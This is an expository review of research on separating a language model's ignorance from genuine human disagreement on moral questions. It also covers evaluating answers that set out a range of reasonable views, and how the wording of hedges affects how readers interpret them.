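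Each estimate correlated most strongly with the quantity it was meant to measure. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true entropy of the dice and −0.12 with the error in the predictions. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the entropy and 0.66 with the error. As Lail revealed more rolls, estimated ignorance fell from 0.19 to 0.05, while estimated disagreement stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true average of 0.89.

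This is good evidence that the separation can work, but the conditions were favorable. Lail gave the regression a measure of how informative each description was, which was a direct clue to when the model was guessing. Nobody could supply such a clue for a moral question without already knowing what the model knows. Total uncertainty also correlated at 0.57 with the error, not far below the 0.66 for ignorance.

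### Stated confidence

It would be much simpler to ask the model how sure it is. In the dice experiment this failed badly.

| Description of the die | Average error (0 is perfect, 2 is the maximum) | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Hint about the direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong hint | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(Lail's main text and appendix give different errors for the third row.)

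When the model had no information about a die, its predictions were about as wrong as when it had a weak hint, but it reported a confidence of 91 instead of nearly 0. Perhaps it treated an undescribed die as an ordinary fair one, and reported high confidence for that reason. The last row is harder to explain, because the model predicted those dice almost perfectly but reported little confidence. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Checking the least confident predictions worked no better than checking predictions chosen at random.

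The same thing could happen with a moral question. A model that reports 90 percent confidence that people are evenly divided may have good evidence of a division, or it may have no evidence and be overconfident in a default answer of 50/50.

### Ranking by ignorance on human answers

Lail's other experiment used ChaosNLI, which contains 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how their judgments would split, with an average stated confidence of 90. Its average error was 0.46, about three times the 0.16 that would arise from chance differences between two groups of 50 people.

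The method started with between zero and ten human answers for each pair, and Lail compared rules for choosing which tenth of the pairs should get more. Ranking by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2, and choosing at random removed 8.3. Ranking by total uncertainty was therefore no better than choosing at random, presumably because it kept selecting pairs on which people were bound to disagree.

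But a rule that picked the pairs with the fewest answers removed 14.3, too close to 15.0 to tell apart. The regression had given nearly every prediction the same weight, equivalent to about five answers, so estimated ignorance depended almost entirely on how many people had already answered. The 83 percent figure is also exploratory. Lail's planned comparison used a related measure of what one more answer is worth, and that measure's advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

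The ChaosNLI results support spending effort where answers are scarce. They provide little evidence that the method can detect which subjects a language model knows less about, because the model seems to have been about equally unfamiliar with every pair. That ability matters most to someone who wants to know why a model hedged. Lail says that testing it requires questions that differ in familiarity and have many human answers each, and knows of no public dataset with both.

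### MoralChoice and its successors

An earlier survey called MoralChoice tried to separate sources of uncertainty in answers to moral questions, rather than questions about dice or sentence pairs. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 language models 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

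The researchers put each scenario in six forms, using three wordings and both orders of the two actions, and sampled several answers to each. They then separated the average entropy within each form from the inconsistency between forms. The arithmetic is the same as in the decomposition above, with question forms in place of possible pools. If a model always helps the mother under three forms and always refuses under the other three, its 1 bit of uncertainty comes entirely from inconsistency between forms. If it splits evenly under every form, the 1 bit comes entirely from entropy within forms.

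Scherrer and colleagues took an even split under every question form as a sign that the question is ambiguous to the model, but it could just as well be a sign of ignorance. Some of the smallest models, from Google and BigScience, were fairly consistent across forms and yet uncertain about low-ambiguity scenarios like the one with the pedestrian. That shows a lack of competence, since no reasonable person disputes the answer. An even split could also have a third cause. They counted a model as split 50/50 on a question form if it gave no valid answer in any sample, so a model that declined to answer would get the same score as one whose answers were evenly divided.

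Most models were uncertain in the high-ambiguity scenarios, as the researchers had expected. Seven had clear preferences, averaging about 80/20, and GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all leaned strongly towards refusing the mother's request. These preferences may be false certainty, but the "high-ambiguity" label is limited evidence of that, because the researchers didn't ask annotators whether the scenarios were ambiguous. They wrote 100 scenarios, had a language model produce more, and removed duplicates and incoherent ones. For the low-ambiguity set, three annotators checked each scenario for a clearly better action.

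Later studies compared models with larger groups of people. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked each model for as many judgments as people had given. The models matched people well on dilemmas with high consensus. Where people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average on the share who found the behaviour acceptable, often because they gave the same verdict nearly every time. A panel of different models did only slightly better, at 30 points. *Who Gets the Kidney?* likewise finds that random variation in one model's answers does not reproduce the variation among people.

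A model's confidence may depend more on how its developer built it than on the question. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) had 32 open models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Confidence varied more between models than between types of dilemma. People strongly prefer to save the larger group and are much less decided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course, but most models were about equally confident on both.

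Kwon and colleagues also report mutual information, but they averaged over scenarios, so it measures how much a model's choice depends on the scenario. This differs from the ignorance term above, because a model that always saved the larger group, whichever lane it was in, would score close to the maximum without being ignorant of anything.

Training can make the problem worse. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) finds that reasoning training that rewards checkable answers made models worse at predicting how annotators would split when the annotators disagreed a lot. This is plausible because the training rewards models for settling on one right answer.

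Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, used 38 Pew Research Center survey questions to look for other signals in a model's output that might track human disagreement. They measured only total uncertainty and chose questions without a correct answer, so that differences in knowledge wouldn't confuse the comparison. That choice suited their purpose, but it left out settled questions that a model can't answer. A tester who wants to know how people are divided on a moral question therefore still needs answers from people.

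### When a model treats disagreement as error

Anyone who collects human answers has to decide how to interpret the disagreement among them. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) analysed more than 250,000 annotations that nearly 700 people made of tweets, news and Reddit comments. The annotators marked which moral concerns each text expressed, such as care, fairness or loyalty. They could mark a post about the heartbreak of seeing children separated from their families at a border as expressing care without having to say whether the separations were wrong.

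Skorski and Landowska say that their approach captures inherent human disagreement, but their statistical model assumes that each text has one true label. It estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake, then combines the annotations to infer the truth. For a text i, the probability that the true label is k is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁ × θ₂ × … ,

where πₖ is how common label k is, and each θ is the probability that a particular annotator would respond as they did if k were true.

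Suppose half of all texts express care. Suppose also that annotators miss it in half of those texts and wrongly report it in 10 percent of the others. These error rates are close to the human averages in the study. One annotator marks a text for care and two don't. If care is present, the probability of these responses is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If it is absent, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The text therefore has a 61 percent chance of expressing care, even though two of the three annotators didn't mark it.

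This is reasonable for a detection task in which people often overlook things. By this standard, the language models missed 19 percent of the moral content on average, while people missed 53 percent. Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert about posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert mostly agreed with the models.

Applying the same assumption to moral verdicts would leave no room for reasonable disagreement. If 100 annotators with those error rates split 50/50 on whether care is present, the calculation makes its presence virtually certain, because only about ten of them should have reported it if it were absent. The other 50 are then counted as mistaken. Lail's method would describe the same 100 people as a divided pool, and the data can't show which description is right. On whether euthanasia is wrong, the one-true-label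 model would count half the public as mistaken because of an assumption about error rates, regardless of the arguments on either side.

### What else is in the spread

Lail's method makes the opposite assumption, that once the system knows the pool, any remaining spread is real disagreement, but some of it isn't. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) found that features of the text, mainly its complexity and emotional tone, explained about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement in a set of arguments, 10 percent in Reddit posts and 18 percent in tweets. A complicated text may raise a harder moral issue, but some annotators probably just read it differently. Falk and Lapesa also trained models to reproduce the spread of human labels. On the Reddit posts, these models remained uncertain even when people agreed, which in a moral adviser would produce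 false balance.

Individual indecision also adds to the spread. Imagine one pool in which half the people are firmly for euthanasia and half firmly against, and another in which everyone is undecided and answers at random. Both have p = 0.5 and 1 bit of disagreement. Lail notes that one answer per person can't separate differences between people from each person's inconsistency. Asking everyone twice would help, because the two answers would always match in the firm pool but only about half the time in the undecided one.

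Who is in the pool matters most. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 members of the public whether a court interpreter may explain a term to a confused witness, and 500 say yes. The system can then estimate this pool's split almost perfectly, so the formula reports 1 bit of disagreement and almost no ignorance. If the researcher had asked 1,000 court interpreters, nearly all might have said that the interpreter must ask permission. The public survey would have given the system no information about the profession's rule, but the formula would report that ignorance as disagreement.

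Asking another 1,000 members of the public wouldn't help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be yes or no. Every observation from one source is a coin toss unrelated to the fact, while a single observation from another source reveals it. A system that draws only on the first source keeps 1 bit of ignorance however much data it collects, even though one observation from the second would remove it all. Uncertainty that more data of the same kind can't reduce can therefore still be ignorance, contrary to a common textbook definition.

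Young also shows that comparing several trained copies of a model is an unreliable way to measure ignorance, because how much the copies differ depends on their training. They can agree perfectly on a question that none of them has learned to answer. The panel of language models in the Reddit study has a similar weakness.

### From a number to a moral verdict

The disagreement term measures reasonable disagreement only if the researcher chooses a pool of informed people who have nothing to gain and reason competently. It would also help to give everyone the relevant facts before they answer, ask them again later, and record their reasons. Choosing these people takes the same judgment as deciding whether a question is contested, so the formula can't replace that judgment. But it can show how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from asking too few of these people.

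If the pool is well chosen, the two numbers have different uses. High ignorance is a reason to consult a source or ask more people before answering, and a tester can act on it without taking a moral position. High disagreement is good evidence that the question is contested, provided ignorance is low and the belief rests on many answers. A tester who had recorded "contested, 75 percent" might then reasonably raise the figure.

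Neither number is evidence for either side. Entropy is 0.72 whether 80 percent of the pool approves of something or 80 percent condemns it. Even the underlying 50/50 split on euthanasia doesn't mean that each view is 50 percent likely to be right, because p measures the share of people who hold a view, not the strength of their arguments.

The formula also measures ignorance only of what the pool thinks. A system could predict the split on euthanasia to the nearest percentage point and still be unable to explain why anyone opposes it, so a low ignorance score does not show that the system is morally competent.

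## Answering a contested question with the range of reasonable views

An AI system that knows a question is contested must still decide how to answer it. One option is an Overton-style answer, a single reply that sets out the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) applied the term to language models in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and distinguished this kind of answer from two others.

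### Three kinds of pluralism

An Overton-pluralistic model includes all the reasonable answers to a question in its response. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks for that perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does.

Suppose 55 percent of a country's adults think euthanasia should be legal. An Overton-pluralistic model would give every user the main positions for and against. A steerable model would give a faithful account of a Catholic bishop's view to a user who asked for one. A distributional model, asked 100 times, would say yes about 55 times and no about 45. That would help a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for it, but each ordinary user would get one verdict at random. With the steerable model, users have to know which perspective to request. Someone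 who has never heard that some disability campaigners oppose euthanasia won't ask for their reasons.

Ordinary training seems to push models towards the Overton format. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that training a raw model to be an assistant makes its responses longer, with one response covering material the raw model would have spread over several. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* finds that the same kind of training makes models worse at adopting a requested perspective and at matching the spread of people's answers. So a current assistant will often list several views without being told to, though these findings don't show that it lists the right ones.

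### Who decides which views are reasonable

To check an Overton-style answer, a tester compares it with a list of the views it should contain, called a reference set. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. Both definitions are looser than the ones used so far, because a view can qualify through popularity alone.

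One proposal is to build the set of reasonable views in stages. Researchers survey a population, group similar answers together, and then ask people which of the resulting views are reasonable. They drop any view with too little support and may remove others for reasons such as safety.

Every stage involves a choice that affects the result. If the researchers group all opponents of euthanasia together, an answer that mentions only the sanctity of life will appear to cover people who worry about pressure on disabled patients. If they count only views with at least 10 percent support, they will exclude a careful position that few people have thought of. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the more basic question of whom a view has to seem reasonable to.

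Researchers have also taken their reference views from very different sources. Some had people vote on one another's statements. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real discussions into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's answer includes. Others used views that a language model wrote and people reviewed. This is the riskiest source for a test of competence, because a view that language models tend to omit may be missing from both the answer and the reference set.

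Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed research published up to mid-October 2026 and found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism. None of them compared countries or subgroups, so a model could do well on a reference set of American views and leave out arguments common in India without any of these studies detecting it.

For moral questions, it makes sense to use surveys to find candidate views, and then to use the procedure for deciding whether a question is contested to remove those that depend on factual errors or self-interest. The survey helps find views the tester hasn't thought of, and examining the reasons for each view helps keep popular mistakes out of the reasonable range.

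### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for comparing an answer with the reference set:

coverage = matching views / views in the reference set

validity = matching views / views in the answer

Suppose the reference set on euthanasia contains five views, and a model's answer gives four.

| View on whether euthanasia should be legal | In the reference set? | In the answer? |
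|---|---|---|
| Yes, for any competent adult who asks, because it is their life | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, but only for dying patients whose pain doctors can't relieve | Yes | Yes |
| No, because it is always wrong to kill an innocent person on purpose | Yes | Yes |
| No, because some patients would feel pressed to stop being a burden | Yes | No |
| Doctors may supply a lethal drug, but patients must take it themselves | Yes | No |
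| Yes, whenever the family agrees, even if a competent patient hasn't asked | No | Yes |

Three views match, so coverage is 3/5 = 0.60 and validity is 3/4 = 0.75. The low coverage reflects a serious omission, because a reader would think that all opponents of euthanasia hold an absolute rule against killing, and might dismiss those opponents after rejecting the rule.

An answer can easily score well on either measure alone. An answer that gave all five reference views and five invented ones would have coverage of 1 but validity of only 0.50. An answer that gave a single reference view would have validity of 1 but coverage of only 0.20.

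The scores also depend on how the tester counts. If the answer restated the rule against killing as "life is sacred" and the tester counted this as another match, validity would rise to 4/5 = 0.80, although the reader would have learned nothing new. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates first. Similarly, if the tester split the worry about pressure in the reference set into pressure from relatives and pressure from the cost of care, coverage would fall from 0.60 to 3/6 = 0.50 with no change in the answer. Scores from two reference sets are therefore hard to compare, even on the same question.

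### What OvertonBench found

The largest test of this kind is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. The 60 questions covered political subjects such as gun control and healthcare, and personal ones such as religion and family. Each participant took three questions and, for each one, wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

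The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions. A model's answer covered a group's view if the group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. They found six groups on the question of whether to tighten gun control or protect gun rights. An answer that covered only two of them, the 61 percent who wanted stricter laws and the 5 percent with a mixed position, would score 2/6 = 0.33. The same answer would score 0.66 in a version that weights each group by its size.

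The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. An answer that satisfied just one group on every question would score 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six groups and that the models satisfied a little over two of them. Even when the researchers counted a view as covered if any of the eight models satisfied the group holding it, the score reached only 0.687.

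These figures probably make the models look worse at listing views than they are. People can find their view in an answer and still rate the answer 3 because only one sentence out of twenty covers that view. Answers that pleased only the largest group on each question would have earned a weighted score of 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. The models seem unlikely to have left out the most popular view that often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them.

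The groups were also small. The 1,208 people responded to three questions each, or about 60 people per question, so a view with 5 percent support had about three holders in the sample, whose ratings decided whether the view counted as covered. A view that 1 percent of Americans hold had less than an even chance of appearing.

The models' ranking depends heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions, and DeepSeek V3 did worst. In an earlier version of *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini came first overall.

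Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with political neutrality, using a separate study in which people judged which of two answers leaned further to one side. Across the seven models and 15 questions in both studies, models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (r = −0.41), but seven models are too few to establish the pattern, since the result is compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.89 to +0.50. The pattern is plausible, because an answer that gives each side's best argument contains sentences that somebody will dislike, whereas "Euthanasia is a deeply personal issue, and laws vary" will strike most people as neutral even though it covers no view. It is safer to conclude that neutrality and coverage are different properties, so a developer who tests only for neutrality won't know whether users are hearing the main views.

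Because studies with people are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' human and predicted scores. But they replaced the ratings of only one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison still came from human ratings. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. This is mostly because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on human ratings and first on Gemini's predictions. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. An automatic judge like this may help a developer discard weak candidates, but it can't replace the people whose views are in question.

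### Training models to give such answers

The simplest way to get an Overton-style answer is to ask the model for one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also describes methods that generate several perspectives separately and then combine them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), Fu, Son and Bogunovic instead trained small models to give several perspectives without being asked.

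They started with a dataset of everyday situations, each with a list of perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. After removing near-duplicates, they had 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each. They first trained the models on 16,000 examples of the format they wanted, a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

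The program gave up to 1.5 points for coverage of the reference perspectives, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for format. To measure coverage, it used a smaller model that estimates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The program matched each perspective in the answer with at most one in the reference set, so an answer couldn't earn points twice for one idea.

The main test scored how strongly an answer implied each reference perspective, as judged by a separate language model.

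| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for an analysis | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked for several perspectives | 27.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, asked for several perspectives | 34.0 |
| Modular Pluralism, which combines comments from several models | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after the new training | 46.7 |

A model with 3 billion parameters thus beat one with 20 billion. Its summaries were also much shorter, at 327 tokens on average compared with 897 for GPT-OSS. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

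The comparison favours the trained models, though. The reference perspectives are mostly values, rights and duties, and the trained models learned to write in those terms. The untrained models were prompted for "historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented viewpoints", so part of each answer covered material that couldn't match the reference perspectives. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring model. On situations with ten reference perspectives, the trained Qwen2.5-3B beat the prompted version by 17.7 points under the main scoring model and by 4.6 under another.

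More seriously, the reward has no term for validity. The euthanasia answer above would earn 1.2 points for its coverage of 0.60 and the full 0.3 for avoiding repetition. Removing the view about families wouldn't change either number, and neither would adding four more invented views, as long as they differed from one another.

When Fu and colleagues gave a trained model the situation "playing video games instead of working when there's no work to do", it listed ten perspectives, including a right to privacy and a duty to contribute to society. Hardly anyone disputes that people may play games when they have nothing else to do. The ten items are considerations more than views, since the same person could accept all of them. An Overton-style answer on euthanasia needs the positions people hold and their reasons for holding them. A list of relevant values doesn't explain how people get from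 those values to a conclusion.

Fu and colleagues also tested their models on the OvertonBench questions, but changed the instructions for the judging model. Under the original instructions, it judged whether a particular person would feel that the whole response represented their view. Fu and colleagues point out that this often favours a response that takes a single stance. Under their instructions, it judges whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view.

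This change can raise an answer's coverage from 0 to 1. Suppose five groups of people each hold one of the five reference views on euthanasia, and an answer explains all five views well. Under the original instructions, the judge might give it a 3 for every group, because four fifths of the answer presents other views. Its coverage would then be 0, since no group reaches the threshold of 4. Under the new instructions, the judge could give it a 4 for every group, and coverage would be 1. The new wording better fits the purpose of an Overton-style answer. But it measures something different, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, so scores under the new instructions aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 from the human study.

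### How a list of views can hide ignorance

A model can score well on coverage and validity without understanding the dispute. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar problem in decisions made for organisations. In one field, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how closely their reasoning followed an organisation's values. Testers who looked only at the outputs would have missed this difference. When a model lists views, its ignorance can take at least three forms.

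A model may be able to list positions but not give the best arguments for them. Neither measure detects this, because a one-line slogan can match a reference view as well as a careful explanation. Follow-up questions work better. For example, an evaluator could ask how two opponents of legalising euthanasia would respond to good evidence that no patients felt pressured to die in countries where it is legal. The evidence should matter a great deal to an opponent who is worried about such pressure, and hardly at all to one who thinks killing is always wrong. If the model answers that both would reconsider, it has failed to connect their positions to their reasons.

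New cases can also help show whether a model understands a view. Take the view that patients must take the drug themselves, and a paralysed patient who can move only her eyes. A model that understands the view will recognise that its holders must either exclude her or accept a device she can trigger with her eyes. It might add that some of them would see having to exclude her as a reason to change their minds. A model that has only learned the slogan will probably repeat that the final decision should belong to the patient, which doesn't settle whether she could use such a device.

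A model may also omit a view that was absent from its training data, or too rare there for the model to recall. Measuring coverage reveals the omission only if the reference set includes that view, so the set should come from people. For assisted dying, the written submissions to a parliamentary inquiry are a good source, because organisations on every side have explained their reasons in their own words. A set built by asking several models is less reliable, because the models may share the same gaps.

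Research on creative tasks suggests that models would leave out minority moral views first, though moral questions may not follow the same pattern. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared responses from five models with people's on tasks such as thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. The models produced common human responses much more easily than unusual ones. Making their output more random raised average coverage on the object task from 0.21 to 0.50, compared with 0.89 for a fresh sample of people, but lowered the share of model responses within the human range from 0.97 to 0.92. A tester could ask the same question many times to find more views, but would then have to check each addition.

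A model may leave out a view that it can explain well. To check for this, the tester can name the missing view and ask the model to explain it. If the explanation is good, the omission may come from a tendency to keep answers short or to agree with the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models cover fewer views when they are given the user's beliefs. The tester should therefore ask the question both with and without a sentence such as "I've always supported euthanasia". If the objections disappear when the sentence is included, teaching the model more about the objections won't fix the omission.

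Finally, a model may add a view that nobody holds, either by combining familiar pieces into a position that sounds plausible or by misreading what people wrote. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test of how well models tell perspectives apart, finds that models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misinterpret concessions. For example, an opponent of euthanasia may write, "Of course some patients suffer terribly, and I understand why they want to die, but the law has to protect everyone else." A model that mistakes the concession for the writer's position will wrongly count the writer as a supporter of euthanasia.

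Low validity can indicate such additions, but the extra view may also be real and missing from the reference set. To find out, the tester can ask the model who holds the view and where they have defended it, then look up the source, because a model that invents a view can also invent a supporter. The tester can also show the view to people from the original survey and see whether anyone agrees. If anyone does, the tester should correct the reference set instead of the model.

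All these checks concern the moral views. In the dementia case, an answer could score 1 on both coverage and validity and still omit the relevant statute, so the tester has to check the legal part separately.

### Objections to the format

One objection is that the method, like the behavioural criterion for classroom controversies, follows opinion. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, a cruel view becomes correct once nearly everyone holds it. The reference set will also change whenever public opinion does. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept this and say researchers will need to update their benchmarks as public debate changes.

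Defenders can reply that opinion doesn't have to be the only test, since Sorensen and colleagues allow researchers to filter the views on other grounds. This answers the objection if researchers assess the reasons people give for their views. But somebody then has to judge those reasons, so a developer using this format still has to take sides. The best a developer can do is publish the views it removed and explain why, so that others can object.

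Even with a filter, some unreasonable views may get through, and an Overton-style answer could then give them the same space as better ones. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that language models struggle to do this. A stricter filter may also exclude reasonable views. The first people to defend a moral reform were usually a tiny minority, and a rule that removed every view with less than 5 percent support would have removed theirs.

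*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* proposes tying each view to a social role instead of presenting anonymous alternatives. An answer on euthanasia might explain what a palliative-care doctor sees at the bedside and why a disability campaigner distrusts official safeguards. This gives readers some idea of what each person knows and has at stake. But it can mislead, because palliative-care doctors disagree with one another, and an answer that attributes a view to all of them rather than some may be inaccurate.

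The most practical objection to listing views is that it doesn't help the user. A woman whose dying father has asked her about euthanasia may find five positions no more useful than no answer. Sorensen and colleagues reply that considering several judgments encourages people to deliberate, and they cite evidence that models' confident but inconsistent advice affects what users decide. This is a good reason not to give her a verdict, but it doesn't show that a list of views is enough.

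Without taking a side, the model can also explain the main point on which the views differ, so that she can work out which view is closest to her own or her father's. It can then offer to reason about his situation from that view, a task for which a steerable model is useful. It can also point out that all five reference views allow doctors to treat his pain better than they do now. If pain is the reason for his request, the family could start with that this afternoon.

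## Telling the reader which kind of uncertainty is meant

A list of views helps readers only if they know why the model gave no verdict. Assistants often open with a phrase such as "this is a complex issue", which is true of nearly every moral question and doesn't explain the hedge. In an answer about euthanasia, the phrase may mean that informed people disagree, while in one about abortion it may mean that the developer doesn't want the model to take a side. The court interpreter may get the same phrase because the model doesn't know her court's rule, and the man wondering whether to move his father into a care home may get it because the answer depends on facts he hasn't mentioned.

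Each of these causes calls for a different next step, so a good reply states the cause and the step together.

| Why the model hedges | What it could write | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree | "Informed people disagree about euthanasia, mainly over how much a patient's choice should count against the risk of pressure on other patients. More facts probably won't settle that." | Weigh the views |
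| The model doesn't know | "I don't know your court's rule on explaining terms. The state's code for court interpreters should have it. Until you've checked, ask the judge first." | Consult the code |
| The user left out a fact | "It depends partly on whether your father understands the danger of living alone. Does he?" | Supply the fact |
| The model is reticent | "I don't volunteer my own view on abortion. That doesn't mean all the answers are equally good. If you want my view, ask me." | Ask for the model's view |

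The choice between "I'm not sure" and "it's unclear" matters. "It's unclear whether an interpreter may explain a term" is false, because anyone who has read the code knows the answer. "I'm not sure whether euthanasia should be legal" is misleading, because it suggests that someone better informed would be sure. When a model withholds its view, its wording also has to match the developer's policy. If it won't give its view even on request, it should say so instead of inviting the user to ask.

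### How people read a hedge

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested both kinds of phrase on 404 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any other resources, such as a web search. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. One of these groups saw answers without hedges, while for the other two, half the answers began with a hedge. The hedge was impersonal for one group ("It's unclear, but it seems like…") and in the first person for the other ("I'm not sure, but it seems like…").

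| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct on all questions | Correct where the AI was wrong | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% | not asked |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate than plain answers did, but also less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain in accuracy, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who hadn't seen its answer did best.

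Kim and colleagues also asked participants why they thought the system had expressed uncertainty. In the impersonal group, 51.5 percent blamed conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3 percent in the first-person group. Only 7.4 percent of the impersonal group blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 20.7 percent of the first-person group. The first difference could be due to chance, but the second (about 7 people against 19) probably isn't. So the pronoun affects how people explain a hedge, but not reliably. Even after reading "I'm not sure", twice as many blamed the information or the question as blamed the system. A few read the hedge as reticence, thinking the system was avoiding liability or wasn't allowed to give medical advice.

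People deciding whether to rely on an answer may not distinguish these causes of uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 88 percent of answers that began "I'm sure it's" and 4 percent of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They also relied on 4 percent of answers that began "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", although that phrase attributes the uncertainty to the question. (The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.) *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

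The closest comparison of the two causes comes from medicine. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians about an AI system that prescribes drugs and passes a case to them when its confidence is low. In one scenario, several drugs were defensible and the evidence didn't clearly favour any of them. In the other, the system's training data included few patients like this one. The clinicians chose what the system should show them.

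| What the clinician wanted to see | Several defensible drugs | Patient rare in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options, with the system's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

About 60 percent of respondents said the two scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches, and 23 percent would have treated them the same way. This suggests that people want different help once they know the cause of the uncertainty, though most respondents came from one university's hospital system. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show that clinicians would prescribe better if they got the help they asked for. More than a third wanted the options even when the system lacked experience, which is reasonable for a doctor who can judge a drug for herself. The court interpreter has less reason to want a model's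 guesses about a rule she doesn't know.

Reporting a disagreement may make readers think less of the people who disagree. In the first of three experiments in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), 100 people read estimates from two bloggers, for example of how often a new medicine works. Some participants read that both bloggers put the figure between 30 and 70 percent. Others read that one said 30 percent and the other 70. The bloggers who agreed on a range scored 41 out of 100 for credibility, and those who disagreed scored 24. Earlier research is less consistent. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports a similar loss of credibility when experts conflict, but also a study in which readers' trust rose when outside researchers raised the doubts.

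Moral disagreement may do less damage than factual disagreement. If two bloggers give different success rates for one medicine, at least one of them must be wrong, and readers may suspect carelessness, but two people who disagree about euthanasia can both have the facts right. A model can reduce the suspicion by explaining who disagrees and why. In the last experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some of the 240 participants rated conflicting sources before learning that the sources were doctors. After they learned this, the rating rose from 39 to 55, about the same as for sources who had agreed on a range. It is unknown whether explaining people's moral reasons would have the same effect.

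No published experiment seems to compare "informed people disagree" with "I don't know" in moral advice. Researchers could fairly easily run one by giving people the same question with one of the four wordings from the first table, then asking whether they think the question has an answer and whom they would consult. If people who read "I don't know your court's rule" looked up the code more often than people who read "it's complex", the wording would have conveyed which kind of uncertainty was meant.

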